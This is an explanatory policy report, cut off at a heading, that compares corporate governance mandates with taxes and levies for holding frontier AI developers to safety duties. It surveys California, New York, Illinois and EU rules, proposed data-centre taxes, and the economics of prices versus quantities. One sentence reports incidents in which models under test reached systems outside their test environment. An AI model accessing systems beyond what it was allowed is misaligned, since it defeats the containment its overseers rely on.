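# Corporate governance duties or taxes and levies: how to assign AI developers' responsibility for safety

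## What does each instrument ask of a developer?

Within limits that vary by country, an AI developer decides how long to test a model, when to release it and what to do about a danger it has found. Governments can use two broad instruments to hold developers responsible for those decisions. The first, a governance mandate, is a legal rule on how a company must run itself and what it must report. It may require the company to form a board committee, maintain internal controls, publish a safety framework or hire an outside auditor. The second, a charge, makes the company pay for something it does, uses or earns. A charge is a tax if the money goes to general revenue and a levy if the law reserves it for a stated purpose.

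Most proposals of either kind target frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Laws often define these developers by revenue and compute, the computing work used to train or run a model. Engineers often measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs.

Both instruments were under political discussion in 2026. On September 29, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary commitment to controls, audits and board oversight. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes a series of proposals from American politicians and AI executives to tax the industry's shares, its profits or the electricity its data centres use.

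### Why a developer may spend too little on safety

The usual case for either instrument starts from the externality, a harm that a company's activity does to people outside its dealings. The textbook example is factory smoke, which the economist Arthur Pigou used in 1920. A developer that releases a model gets the revenue and perhaps a lead over its rivals, while much of the harm from accidents or misuse falls on strangers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. For instance, if someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim suffers psychological and social harm that is not part of the cost of developing the product.

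In a hypothetical example, a developer has a model ready for sale, and two more months of testing would cost it $40 million in wages and lost sales. The tests would cut the chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage from 1% to 0.5%. Expected harm (the chance times the damage) would fall from $100 million to $50 million, so the tests are worth their cost. But the developer bears only a tenth of the damage, through lost customers and lawsuits.

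| $ million | Release now | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the tests | 0 | 40 |
| Expected harm to the developer | 10 | 5 |
| Expected harm to others | 90 | 45 |
| Developer's total with no charge | 10 | 45 |
| Developer's total with a charge equal to the expected harm to others | 100 | 90 |
| Developer's total with a flat charge of 90 per release | 100 | 135 |

With no charge, the developer compares $10 million with $45 million and releases at once, although testing would leave everyone, taken together, $10 million better off. A charge equal to the expected harm to others (the externality) leads the developer to test first, because it now counts that harm as its own cost. Economists call this a corrective or Pigouvian tax. The flat charge in the last row raises at least as much money but gives the developer no reason to test, because it owes the same sum whether or not it tests. At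 most, the flat charge stops the release altogether, if the model would have earned less than $100 million.

A governance mandate addresses a different weakness, which is that managers may underestimate the risk. Suppose the developer bore nine tenths of the damage, but its managers thought an accident was a tenth as likely as it really is. They would estimate the company's expected loss at $9 million and release without spending $40 million on testing to halve that loss. An auditor who showed them the true odds would persuade them to test first, even without a tax or levy, because releasing immediately would cost the company an expected $90 million and testing first would cost $85 million. The developer in the table already knows the odds, so the same audit would change nothing unless the law also required the company to act on the result.

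AI safety researchers often call a cost like this $40 million an "alignment tax" or "safety tax", although no government collects it. The Alignment Forum's *Alignment Tax* defines it as the extra cost of building an aligned system (one that does what its developers intend) compared with an unaligned one. That cost may be developers' time, extra compute or weaker performance. A corrective tax, which a government does collect, is one way to make it worthwhile for developers to accept a safety tax.

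It is harder to say how closely real developers resemble the one in the table. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) drew on economic theory and on studies of other industries, where firms in highly competitive markets with high fixed costs, low marginal costs and strong network effects tend to spend too little on safety, but it noted that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. Markets do reward some safety, because unhappy customers can take their business elsewhere, though people who are harmed without being customers cannot. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Competition generally drives the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's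 profit. The provider may invest too little, because its fees capture only part of the value that its safety work creates. Tsoy's analysis covers only lower-impact errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophes.

Rivalry between developers adds a second pressure. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) contains an early version of the argument that a company has reason to move money from responsible development to speed if the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates the effect. The paper models three labs racing from the automation of machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each lab wants the commercial prize for arriving early and counts only its own share of the hazard that its speed adds. The labs take 18 months when they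 race, compared with 69 months under a common rule on the share of compute that goes to research.

These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. The model assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and it ignores both customers' gains and the losses of everyone outside the labs. In the model, the contest for the prize explains about 65% of the extra risk from racing, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. Both shares are averages, because the share depends on which pressure Gan removes first. A charge that covered only the harm to others would therefore leave a good part of the motive to race in place. So would a rule on safety effort alone. Requiring every lab to put 25% of its compute into safety, up from 5%, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under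 the common rule on research.

### What a governance mandate requires

A governance mandate changes who inside the company must know about a risk, decide what to do about it and answer for it. Much of it is management-based regulation, in which the law requires a company to make and follow its own plan for controlling a risk but does not prescribe the technology or the result. This approach is attractive because developers know things about their models that regulators do not, and because a detailed technical rule may be obsolete within months. The National Law Review makes this point in its analysis of the White House accord. The accord's four layers match most of the parts that a binding mandate would have.

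The oldest corporate governance duties fall on directors. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, directors owe a duty of oversight, known from the 1996 Caremark case. They must try in good faith to set up a reporting system that brings serious risks to the board, and they must act on its warnings. Shareholders enforce the duty by suing directors on the company's behalf, and to win they must show bad faith, not just poor judgment. People harmed by the company's product cannot bring this suit unless they are shareholders.

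A mandate can also require a board committee with a defined task. Under the accord, an independent committee receives the reports of the internal and external auditors and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. Directors therefore see test results when management may have large financial reasons to release a model anyway. Stock exchanges already enforce a similar rule on audit committees by threatening to delist companies that break it. For companies without listed shares, a regulator would have to enforce the rule.

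Internal controls are the company's own checks on its work. Under the accord, as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, they should monitor "the capabilities and alignment" of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Internal audit then tests whether the controls work. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, stresses that it is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, typically to the audit committee. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes the main use of such a unit as settling who is responsible for assessing systemic risk, a task that the European Union's code of practice assigns to developers of the most advanced models. Regulators can enforce such duties by inspecting records and by penalising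 officers who certify controls falsely, as American securities law does for financial reporting.

Disclosure informs people outside the company, mainly through a safety framework, in which a developer publishes how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Frameworks often include "if-then" commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon, the developer tightens security and restricts access. Where the law requires publication, a regulator or attorney general can seek a fine from a company that publishes nothing or publishes something false.

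The last part is the outside audit, an independent assessment of whether controls and monitoring work as the company intends. To enforce it, a regulator must be able to penalise a company that hires no auditor and to bar an auditor who is unfit or too close to the client. The accord provides neither power. It also specifies no auditor qualifications or testing methods, does not require anyone to publish the findings, and assigns no agency to supervise compliance.

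Even if all five parts were binding, they would do little to define how safe a model must be. Unless the law added a duty to act, a company could record a danger, discuss it in committee, disclose it and still release the model.

### What a charge requires

A charge changes what an activity costs without dictating how the company is organised. The law has to set a base, which is the thing it charges (compute, revenue, or tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), and a rate, which is the amount per unit of the base. It must also name a taxpayer, who may not be the one who bears the burden once prices have adjusted. Economists call the question of who bears it "incidence".

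A developer can respond to a tax on the electricity that AI uses in several ways. It might design its models to give shorter answers, replace part of its system with a method that needs less computing, or raise its prices and let customers cut back. All of these can serve the purpose of the tax, provided that the substitute does less harm than what it replaces. The response depends on what is taxed, and sometimes a small difference in wording changes it. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax on the electricity a data centre consumes rewards lower consumption, while a tax on the capacity it reserves from the grid rewards steadier demand. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) also lists electricity, carbon emissions and FLOP as possible bases, but its aim is to penalise inefficient computing, and an efficient model can still be dangerous.

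The timing of the charge also matters. A developer pays an ex ante charge, like the one in the table, on expected harm before anything has gone wrong, and an ex post charge on harm that has already happened.

A charge does not forbid release, so a company that still finds release profitable after paying may go ahead, and may come to regard the payment as a licence. Faivre and Cen count this as a weakness but also a strength, because a ban may be too strong a response to an activity that also does good. They doubt that some harms should be priced at all, because a tax on privacy violations or discrimination would suggest that some amount of either is acceptable from anyone who pays.

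### Three purposes, three different taxes

Besides correction, Faivre and Cen give two purposes for taxing AI: to redistribute its costs and gains, and to fund the public bodies that oversee it. Each of the three calls for a different tax base and rate.

A corrective tax needs a base that is as close as possible to the harmful activity and that the taxpayer can reduce. Its rate should be close to the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others. Catastrophic risk arguably fits the definition of an externality, because developers keep the gains of frontier work while the danger extends to society at large and future generations, though the probability and size of that risk are speculative. A redistributive tax can instead fall on profits above some normal level, and need not track any particular harmful act. To fund oversight, a government can tax the activity that creates work for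 the regulator, such as very large training runs, and set the rate to cover the regulator's budget.

A charge that serves one of these purposes well may serve another badly. A tax on unusually high profits would reach the companies that earn most from large models, but a careful company and a careless one with equal profits would pay the same. A corrective tax raises less money the better it works. In the table, it raises $90 million from a developer that skips the tests and $45 million from one that runs them, so an agency funded by this tax would lose half its income when the developer started running the tests.

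An oversight levy may be too small to correct anything. Faivre and Cen report that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American standards agency, requested $73 million for its AI work in fiscal year 2027, including an expanded centre for AI standards. If six companies split this sum equally, each would pay about $12 million, less than a third of the cost of the two months of testing in the example. Legislators can also spend the revenue on something else unless the law reserves it for oversight.

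### The main alternatives

Liability requires a developer to compensate people for harm it has caused, and victims enforce this duty in court. It resembles an ex post charge, except that the money goes to the victim. But victims may be unable to trace a harm to a particular design choice, or to identify which of several companies in the chain is responsible. A company may also be judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay for all the harm it causes, so liability does not fully deter it.

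Developers can pay an insurer a premium to cover part of that bill, and an insurer that can tell safe developers from unsafe ones can charge the unsafe ones more. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI perils seen so far, but catastrophic risks are a separate problem.

An approval rule allows a company to release a product only after a public authority has permitted it. It is the only one of these instruments that takes the release decision away from the developer.

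## Which laws and proposals use them today?

By December 2026, three American states had passed laws imposing governance duties on frontier developers. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027. The European Union binds the same companies through its AI Act and a code of practice. Taxes and levies are at an earlier stage. Virginia has enacted a tax on the electricity that data centres use, but Congress has passed none of the proposed federal charges. Their sponsors mostly want to pay for lost jobs and higher power bills, or to distribute the industry's gains.

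### Three state laws on one template

California provided the template with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in September 2025. The law defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A large frontier developer also has annual gross revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue.

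California requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report on each new model, giving its release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Large developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. According to ZwillGen (2025), another law firm, they have to update it every year, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers. A company with a big enough model but only $400 million in revenue would have to publish the reports but not a framework.

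The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. In the text reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), it is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on, use of, or release of a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The framework therefore need not cover harms such as a faked intimate image of one person, which fall far below that threshold.

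SB 53 is management-based regulation. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but the company decides whether that means a board committee, a safety officer or something else. If the company breaks its own framework, the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2025). The maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual sales for a company at the revenue threshold, and a smaller share for a larger company.

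New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter and designed differently, but legislators amended it to follow California's law. The act's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must report critical incidents to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the agency regular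 summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, as the Illinois Senate GOP notes in *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Reports on released models alone would miss the risks from models used only internally.

The main new requirement in Illinois is an annual independent audit of each large developer, starting January 1, 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes this requirement as the first of its kind in the United States. The auditor must verify that the developer complies with its own safety framework, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. A developer could therefore pass by following a weak framework. The law applies even when only part of the work on a model takes place in Illinois, so a developer cannot avoid it by having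 its headquarters in California.

### California's two laws on auditors

In September 2026 California enacted two further laws on AI auditing, and neither makes a developer undergo an audit. They regulate the auditors.

SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risk. They may charge the companies they assess market rates, but payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must also have a procedure for suspending organisations that have conflicts of interest or misrepresent their findings. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, said it put California in the lead on assessing AI's risks. But the final text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to hire one of these organisations to build or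 deploy a model. If someone sues a developer over harm from its system, a court can treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

Under AB 1405, only auditors on a state register may offer or conduct the audits the law covers from January 1, 2029. A registered auditor may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or take on an audit if a financial or business tie would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors pay an annual fee into a fund that pays for running the scheme.

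### Europe, the White House and Congress

The European AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models can follow the code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must satisfy the Act in some other way.

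The code is more specific than SB 53 about who inside the company is responsible for risk. The board, through a committee or another suitable body, oversees how the company manages systemic risk. Managers are responsible for particular risks, a chief risk officer or similar officer supports and monitors them, and an assurance function such as internal audit checks whether the arrangements work. The penalties are also much larger than SB 53's, since the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could owe €600 million.

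The four layers of the White House accord divide the work in much the same way. The accord also commits companies to making sure their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, which the state laws' general language does not spell out. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects this wording to incidents disclosed by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, in which models under test reached systems outside the test environment. The six companies face no penalty for breaking the accord, but they agreed that it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law. The National Law Review considers that sentence possibly the most interesting in the document.

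Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one and would expand the reporting of safety incidents. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors with people doing little of the work. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. All unfinished bills will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

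| Governance measure | Who is covered | Main duties | Status and sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | In force; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Effective January 1, 2027; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
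| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | As in California, plus an annual outside audit | Most provisions effective January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Auditors that seek state designation | Expertise, independence, annual report | Criteria due by January 1, 2028; loss of designation |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors | Registration, fees, independence | From January 1, 2029; removal from the register |
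| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Risk assessment; under the code, board oversight and named risk owners | In force; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Controls, internal checks, outside audit, board committee | Voluntary; no penalty |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's rewrite | Frontier developers | Incident reports; disclosure and audits for self-improvement | Under revision |

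### Charges on data centres

Most of the charges under discussion fall on data centres, whose operators are not always the companies that train the models. The most developed is an excise tax, meaning a tax on one particular product or activity, proposed by Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon. Wyden, who will chair the Senate Finance Committee in the new Congress, released a draft on October 23, 2026, together with a bill that would widen unemployment insurance and support people who retrain after losing work to AI. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) presents the tax as a way to fund help for workers.

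The proposed tax would apply to data-centre operators' gross receipts, meaning all their income before costs. In August, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) suggested a "low single-digit rate". According to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026), the October draft does not specify the rate, but would make it higher for data centres that serve hyperscalers, the largest cloud-computing companies.

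Gross receipts are hard to measure when a company uses its own data centre for its own AI service, because no one buys the computing. The staff paper deals with this by setting a minimum taxable amount. Officials would add part of the cost of the buildings and equipment to the year's running expenses, then add a profit margin. They would tax the result or the actual receipts, whichever was greater. If the counted part of the buildings and equipment is $400 million, running expenses are $100 million and the margin is 20%, the minimum is $600 million. At an illustrative rate of 3%, the operator would owe $18 million. If the same data centre had sold $800 million of computing, it would owe $24 million.

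The staff paper would also exempt small corporate IT departments and small local operators that do not serve a hyperscaler. All but the largest companies would get relief for equipment installed before 2024. A frontier developer that rents its computing power would not owe the tax itself, though the data centre might pass it on through higher prices.

Critics object to taxing receipts rather than profit, because the tax is due whether or not the operator makes money. At a 10% profit margin, a 3% tax on receipts takes 30% of the profit. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* argues that, together with existing taxes, the tax could take more than a data centre's entire profit in some parts of the country. That estimate depends on a rate that Wyden has not yet set.

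Other senators also want to tax data centres. Ruben Gallego has proposed a 10% excise on their gross revenue. Bernie Moreno, a Republican, would tax large AI data centres at 100% of any incentives they receive from state and local governments, which would cancel the subsidy. Elizabeth Warren wants an excise that rises with a data centre's energy use, partly to make up for higher household electricity bills, as Jacobs reports in *Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI data centers as power bills climb*. In the House, Andrea Salinas has introduced the *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*, which would put an excise on data centres' electricity. At an illustrative rate of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, a data centre drawing 100 megawatts around the clock would pay about $8.8 million a year.

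Virginia is the only one of these governments to have enacted such a tax. After months of budget negotiations in 2026, its lawmakers imposed the country's first excise tax on data centres' electricity use, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026). They kept the state's sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment, so Virginia still subsidises building data centres.

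Congress may adopt the federal plans a part at a time. Mayer Brown thinks it is unlikely to pass a stand-alone data-centre tax bill but could attach the tax to a larger bill, such as the renewal of highway spending. In *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), Akin expects the easiest target to be the tax breaks that data centres share with other businesses, because senators of both parties have bills to remove some of them. The Tax Foundation, a research group, estimates that ending one of these breaks for AI data centres, the immediate write-off of new equipment, would raise $29.9 billion over ten years.

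### Charges that would share the gains

A few proposals target the AI companies themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a 50% tax, paid in stock, that would give the public a stake in the industry. Because the companies would hand over shares instead of cash, the cost would fall on existing shareholders and would not reduce the money available for research or testing. Senator Mark Kelly's 2025 roadmap, *AI for America*, calls for leading AI companies to contribute to an AI Horizon Fund that would pay for retraining and infrastructure. While running for governor of California, Tom Steyer proposed a charge on AI companies.

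| Charge | Base and rate | Use of the money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia excise | Electricity that data centres consume | Contribution to energy costs | Enacted in 2026 |
| Wyden | Gross receipts of data-centre operators; rate undecided | Help for workers | Discussion draft |
| Warren | Data centres' energy use; bigger centres pay more | Relief on power bills, investment in people | Proposal |
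| Sanders | 50%, payable in company stock | Public stake in the industry | Proposal |
| Kelly | Contributions from leading AI companies | Retraining and infrastructure | Proposal |

### How well the division holds

Safety duties mostly take the form of governance mandates, while charges mostly serve other ends. The documents' wording supports this reading. SB 53's duties centre on deaths, injuries and large-scale damage. Wyden's staff paper lists energy prices, water, noise, farmland and "workforce upheaval" as the burdens data centres impose, and does not mention dangerous models.

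There are exceptions, though the clearest are small. California charges auditors a registration fee, which is a levy in the strict sense and funds part of a safety regime, but developers do not pay it. In Illinois, the bill that the Senate passed requires developers to file disclosure statements and pay fees, according to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). If those fees are in the final law, frontier developers will pay a charge under a safety statute. A filing fee helps cover a regulator's costs, but it does not rise when a developer takes more risk.

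Some legislators also hope to use taxes to address harm to society and to global security, according to Gordon and Patel in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*. They mention proposals to tax the computing power used to build or run models, but complain that the debate has moved to the choice of tax before lawmakers have answered more basic questions about their aims. Concerns about prices don't always lead to taxes, either. The White House responded to anger over electricity prices with a voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge.

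Politics probably explains much of the pattern. Akin cites a count by Ballotpedia, an election encyclopedia, in which voters had backed limits on data centres in 52 of the 53 local measures decided by mid-November. Data centres are an obvious thing to tax for a politician who wants to respond to those voters. Nothing in this record shows that lawmakers considered a corrective tax on dangerous development and judged it inadequate.

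### Compute and revenue as legal thresholds

Existing laws already use compute and revenue, the two quantities that a tax on developers would most naturally use. California, New York and Illinois use compute to decide which models are powerful enough to regulate, and revenue to decide which companies can bear the heavier duties. Europe uses compute to decide which models to presume pose a systemic risk. Wyden's staff paper suggests similar thresholds for its anti-avoidance rules, such as $25 billion in data-centre assets or $2 billion a year in spending on data-centre services. The spending test could identify a frontier developer that owns no data centre, although the data-centre operator would still pay the tax.

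A legislature that wanted a levy on frontier developers could therefore borrow its definition of who pays from SB 53. It would still have to decide how the levy should grow with a developer's size, because a threshold only determines whether a duty applies. Under SB 53, frontier developers with revenues of $501 million and $50 billion have the same duties and the same maximum penalty for each violation. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would cost the smaller developer about $500,000 and the larger one $50 million.

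## What criteria can decide between them?

A legislature that can define who should pay a charge still has to decide whether the charge would make models safer than a rule would. Economists and legal scholars have compared charges with rules for half a century, mostly for pollution and accidents. They have found that which instrument works better depends on facts about the harm, the company and the regulator, and those facts can serve as criteria.

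### When a fixed quantity beats a price

Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, asked whether a regulator should order a company to produce a fixed amount of something, such as clean air, or set a price for it and let the company choose the amount. If the regulator knew everything, the choice would not matter, because for each amount there is a price that leads the company to choose it. The choice matters when the regulator must commit before it knows the company's costs. The regulator then can't be sure how much the company will produce at a given price, or what it will cost the company to produce a given amount.

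Weitzman's main result is a formula for the expected advantage of a price over an order:

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

C″ is how much the cost of one more unit rises with each unit the company adds. B″ is the same measure for the benefit, and it is negative because each extra unit of safety is worth less than the one before. σ² (the variance) is the average squared error in the regulator's estimate of the cost of one more unit. The price is the better choice when Δ is positive, and the order is better when it is negative.

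Suppose a regulator wants a developer to test a model before release. It expects testing at the six-month mark to cost $10 million a month and prevent $10 million a month of expected harm, so six months looks right. Its cost estimate is equally likely to be $2 million a month too high or too low, so σ² is 4. The monthly cost rises by $2 million with each extra month, so C″ is 2. The regulator can order six months of testing, or it can impose a charge that falls by $10 million for every month of testing. Under the charge, the developer tests until further testing would cost more than it saves in charges, which takes seven months if costs turn out low and five if they turn out high. The table compares those outcomes with the six-month order.

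| $ million | Low costs: developer adds a seventh month | High costs: developer drops the sixth month |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of that month | 9 | 11 |
| Harm it prevents if B″ = −0.5 | 9.75 | 10.25 |
| Advantage of the charge if B″ = −0.5 | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| Harm it prevents if B″ = −5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Advantage of the charge if B″ = −5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

When B″ is −0.5, the regulator should use the price, because the developer will test more when testing is cheap and less when it is expensive, and a month of testing prevents about as much harm either way. When B″ is −5, the regulator should fix the quantity. Under a price, the developer would save $11 million by dropping the sixth month of testing, but that month would have prevented $12.5 million of harm.

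For AI, a steep harm curve (a large negative B″) would mean something close to a threshold, where slightly too little safety allows a lot of harm and slightly more than enough adds almost no benefit. Weitzman's examples include the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming, and a defence just strong enough to neutralise an opponent's offence. Protecting a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) from theft may be similar, since security that a capable attacker can just defeat is worth little. If so, a regulator should set a security standard instead of a price for weak security. Mistakes like the bad legal advice in Tsoy's model look more like the flat case, because twice as many of them probably do about twice as much harm. These curve shapes are guesses.

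Weitzman also thought that prices can be a disastrous choice far more often than quantities can. Prices are dangerous, for example, when marginal cost hardly rises as the company does more, because a small error in the estimate moves the company a long way from the target. If C″ were 0.4 in the example, the same $2 million error would lead the developer to test for either one month or eleven. The charge would then do $1.25 million worse than the order, even with the flatter harm curve.

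The formula leaves out the regulator's uncertainty about the harm, which hurts both instruments almost equally and so gives no reason to prefer one. The exception is when models that cost more to test are also more dangerous. Suppose a month of testing prevents $1 million more harm when costs are high and $1 million less when they are low. In the flat case, the charge then goes from a $0.75 million advantage to a $0.25 million disadvantage, because the developer cuts back on testing when it is most useful. Such a link between cost and danger seems plausible for frontier models, whose new capabilities may make them both harder to test and more dangerous.

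A price does better when many companies have unrelated costs, because those that can improve safety cheaply do more of it. Under Weitzman's formula for several producers, having six developers with completely unrelated costs would turn the $1.5 million loss in the steep case into a gain of about $0.6 million. But frontier developers use similar methods, so their costs probably move together. The formula also assumes that one company's output can replace another's, but extra security at one developer does not make up for a theft at another.

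### A charge that follows the harm

Weitzman's comparison depends on the regulator having to set a single rate. Kaplow and Shavell (2002) argue in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation* that this restriction is usually unnecessary. A government can publish a schedule in which the rate changes with the amount of harm, much as income tax rates change with income.

In the steep case above, the schedule would cut the developer's bill by $15 million a month at the five-month mark, $10 million at six and $5 million at seven. The developer would then test for about nine days more than six months if its costs were low and about nine days less if they were high. This schedule does almost $0.3 million better than the six-month order, whereas the single rate did $1.5 million worse. The steeper the harm curve, the less the developer departs from six months, so near a threshold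 the best schedule works much like a fixed limit.

The regulator also needs less information to write the schedule. It must know only the harm, whereas to find the best single rate or quantity it must also know the range of possible costs. If the harm is uncertain, Kaplow and Shavell would set the schedule equal to expected harm. They point out that a fixed limit is itself a crude schedule, with a charge of zero up to the limit and a prohibitive charge beyond it. A limit can therefore do no better than the best schedule, even when the size of the harm is uncertain.

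Weitzman considered schedules but set them aside because he thought they were expensive to draw up and hard to understand. Kaplow and Shavell reply that taxpayers already look up their income tax in a table. Their argument is the better one when a single company causes harm that can be measured.

Weitzman also cites emergencies, such as a rescue that needs a certain number of flights. An authority that only set a price might get too few flights. Kaplow and Shavell reply that in a pollution emergency the government can announce a higher tax as quickly as a lower limit. Their reply addresses speed, but a single new price would still leave the number of flights uncertain.

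The argument for schedules is weaker where several companies add to the same danger. The right rate for each company then depends on what the others do, and no company knows its exact rate until the period is over. Kaplow and Shavell expect companies to learn to predict the rate after a modest number of periods, as they predict the prices of their supplies. The government could also announce a simple rate and adjust it as it sees how companies respond. Both methods need repeated rounds in which errors are tolerable, which catastrophic risks may not allow. Kaplow and Shavell also leave administrative costs and politics out of their analysis.

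A more basic difficulty is that their tax depends on something the government can observe, such as the amount of sulphur dioxide that factories emit. The government has no comparable way to measure the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon. Weitzman describes the same problem in mining, where it is difficult or impossible to record how much pollution seeps into the ground from an open-pit mine, but an inspector can easily check whether the mine has installed a given control technology. When harm is this hard to measure, a price may be at a disadvantage from the start.

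### What carries over from liability

Courts can avoid part of this problem because they wait until the harm has happened. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compares making companies pay for accidents with regulating their safety directly. He finds four determinants of which is better:

- whether the company or the authority knows more about the risk
- whether the company could pay for all the harm
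- whether it might escape being sued
- how much each system costs to run

He concludes that government should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. A charge differs from both liability and regulation, so not all the determinants apply to it in the same way.

Knowledge matters even more for an ex ante charge than for liability, because officials must estimate harm before it occurs, while a court has to assess only the harm that occurred. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, finds that taxes create poor incentives because they do not reflect everything that affects expected harm. A tax on the size of a training run, for example, would be the same whether a developer guards its weights well or badly. In a longer article, *Corrective Taxation versus Liability as a Solution to the Problem of Harmful Externalities* (2011),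 he uses this weakness to help explain why governments have applied corrective taxes mainly to pollution.

Ability to pay limits an ex post charge just as it limits liability. Suppose the developer in the report's opening example had to pay for the full $10 billion of damage but owned only $2 billion. Its expected loss would be $20 million if it released at once and $50 million if it tested first, so it would skip the tests. The developer could afford the ex ante charge in that example, which is at most $90 million and would still reward it for testing.

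A charge has the advantage when companies might escape suit, since the government can collect it even if no victim can trace the harm. Shavell recommends using liability fully and adding a tax only for the harm that liability doesn't cover. If victims could recover 60% of the $90 million in expected harm, the tax would cover the remaining $36 million. Companies may still escape a charge by, for example, moving the taxed activity to another country.

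Waiting for an accident costs less to administer, at least when accidents are rare. Shavell (2012) notes in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that authorities ordinarily assess compliance with regulation whether or not harm has occurred, while courts consider negligence (a failure to take reasonable care) only after it has. If inspecting each model cost $1 million, 1% of releases led to an accident, and each resulting trial cost $5 million, trials would cost an average of $50,000 per release, compared with $1 million for inspection. An ex ante charge has the same drawback as inspection, because officials must assess the danger of every model. But the saving from waiting is small next to the $50 million of expected harm that two months of testing would prevent in the opening example.

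### When companies should write the plan

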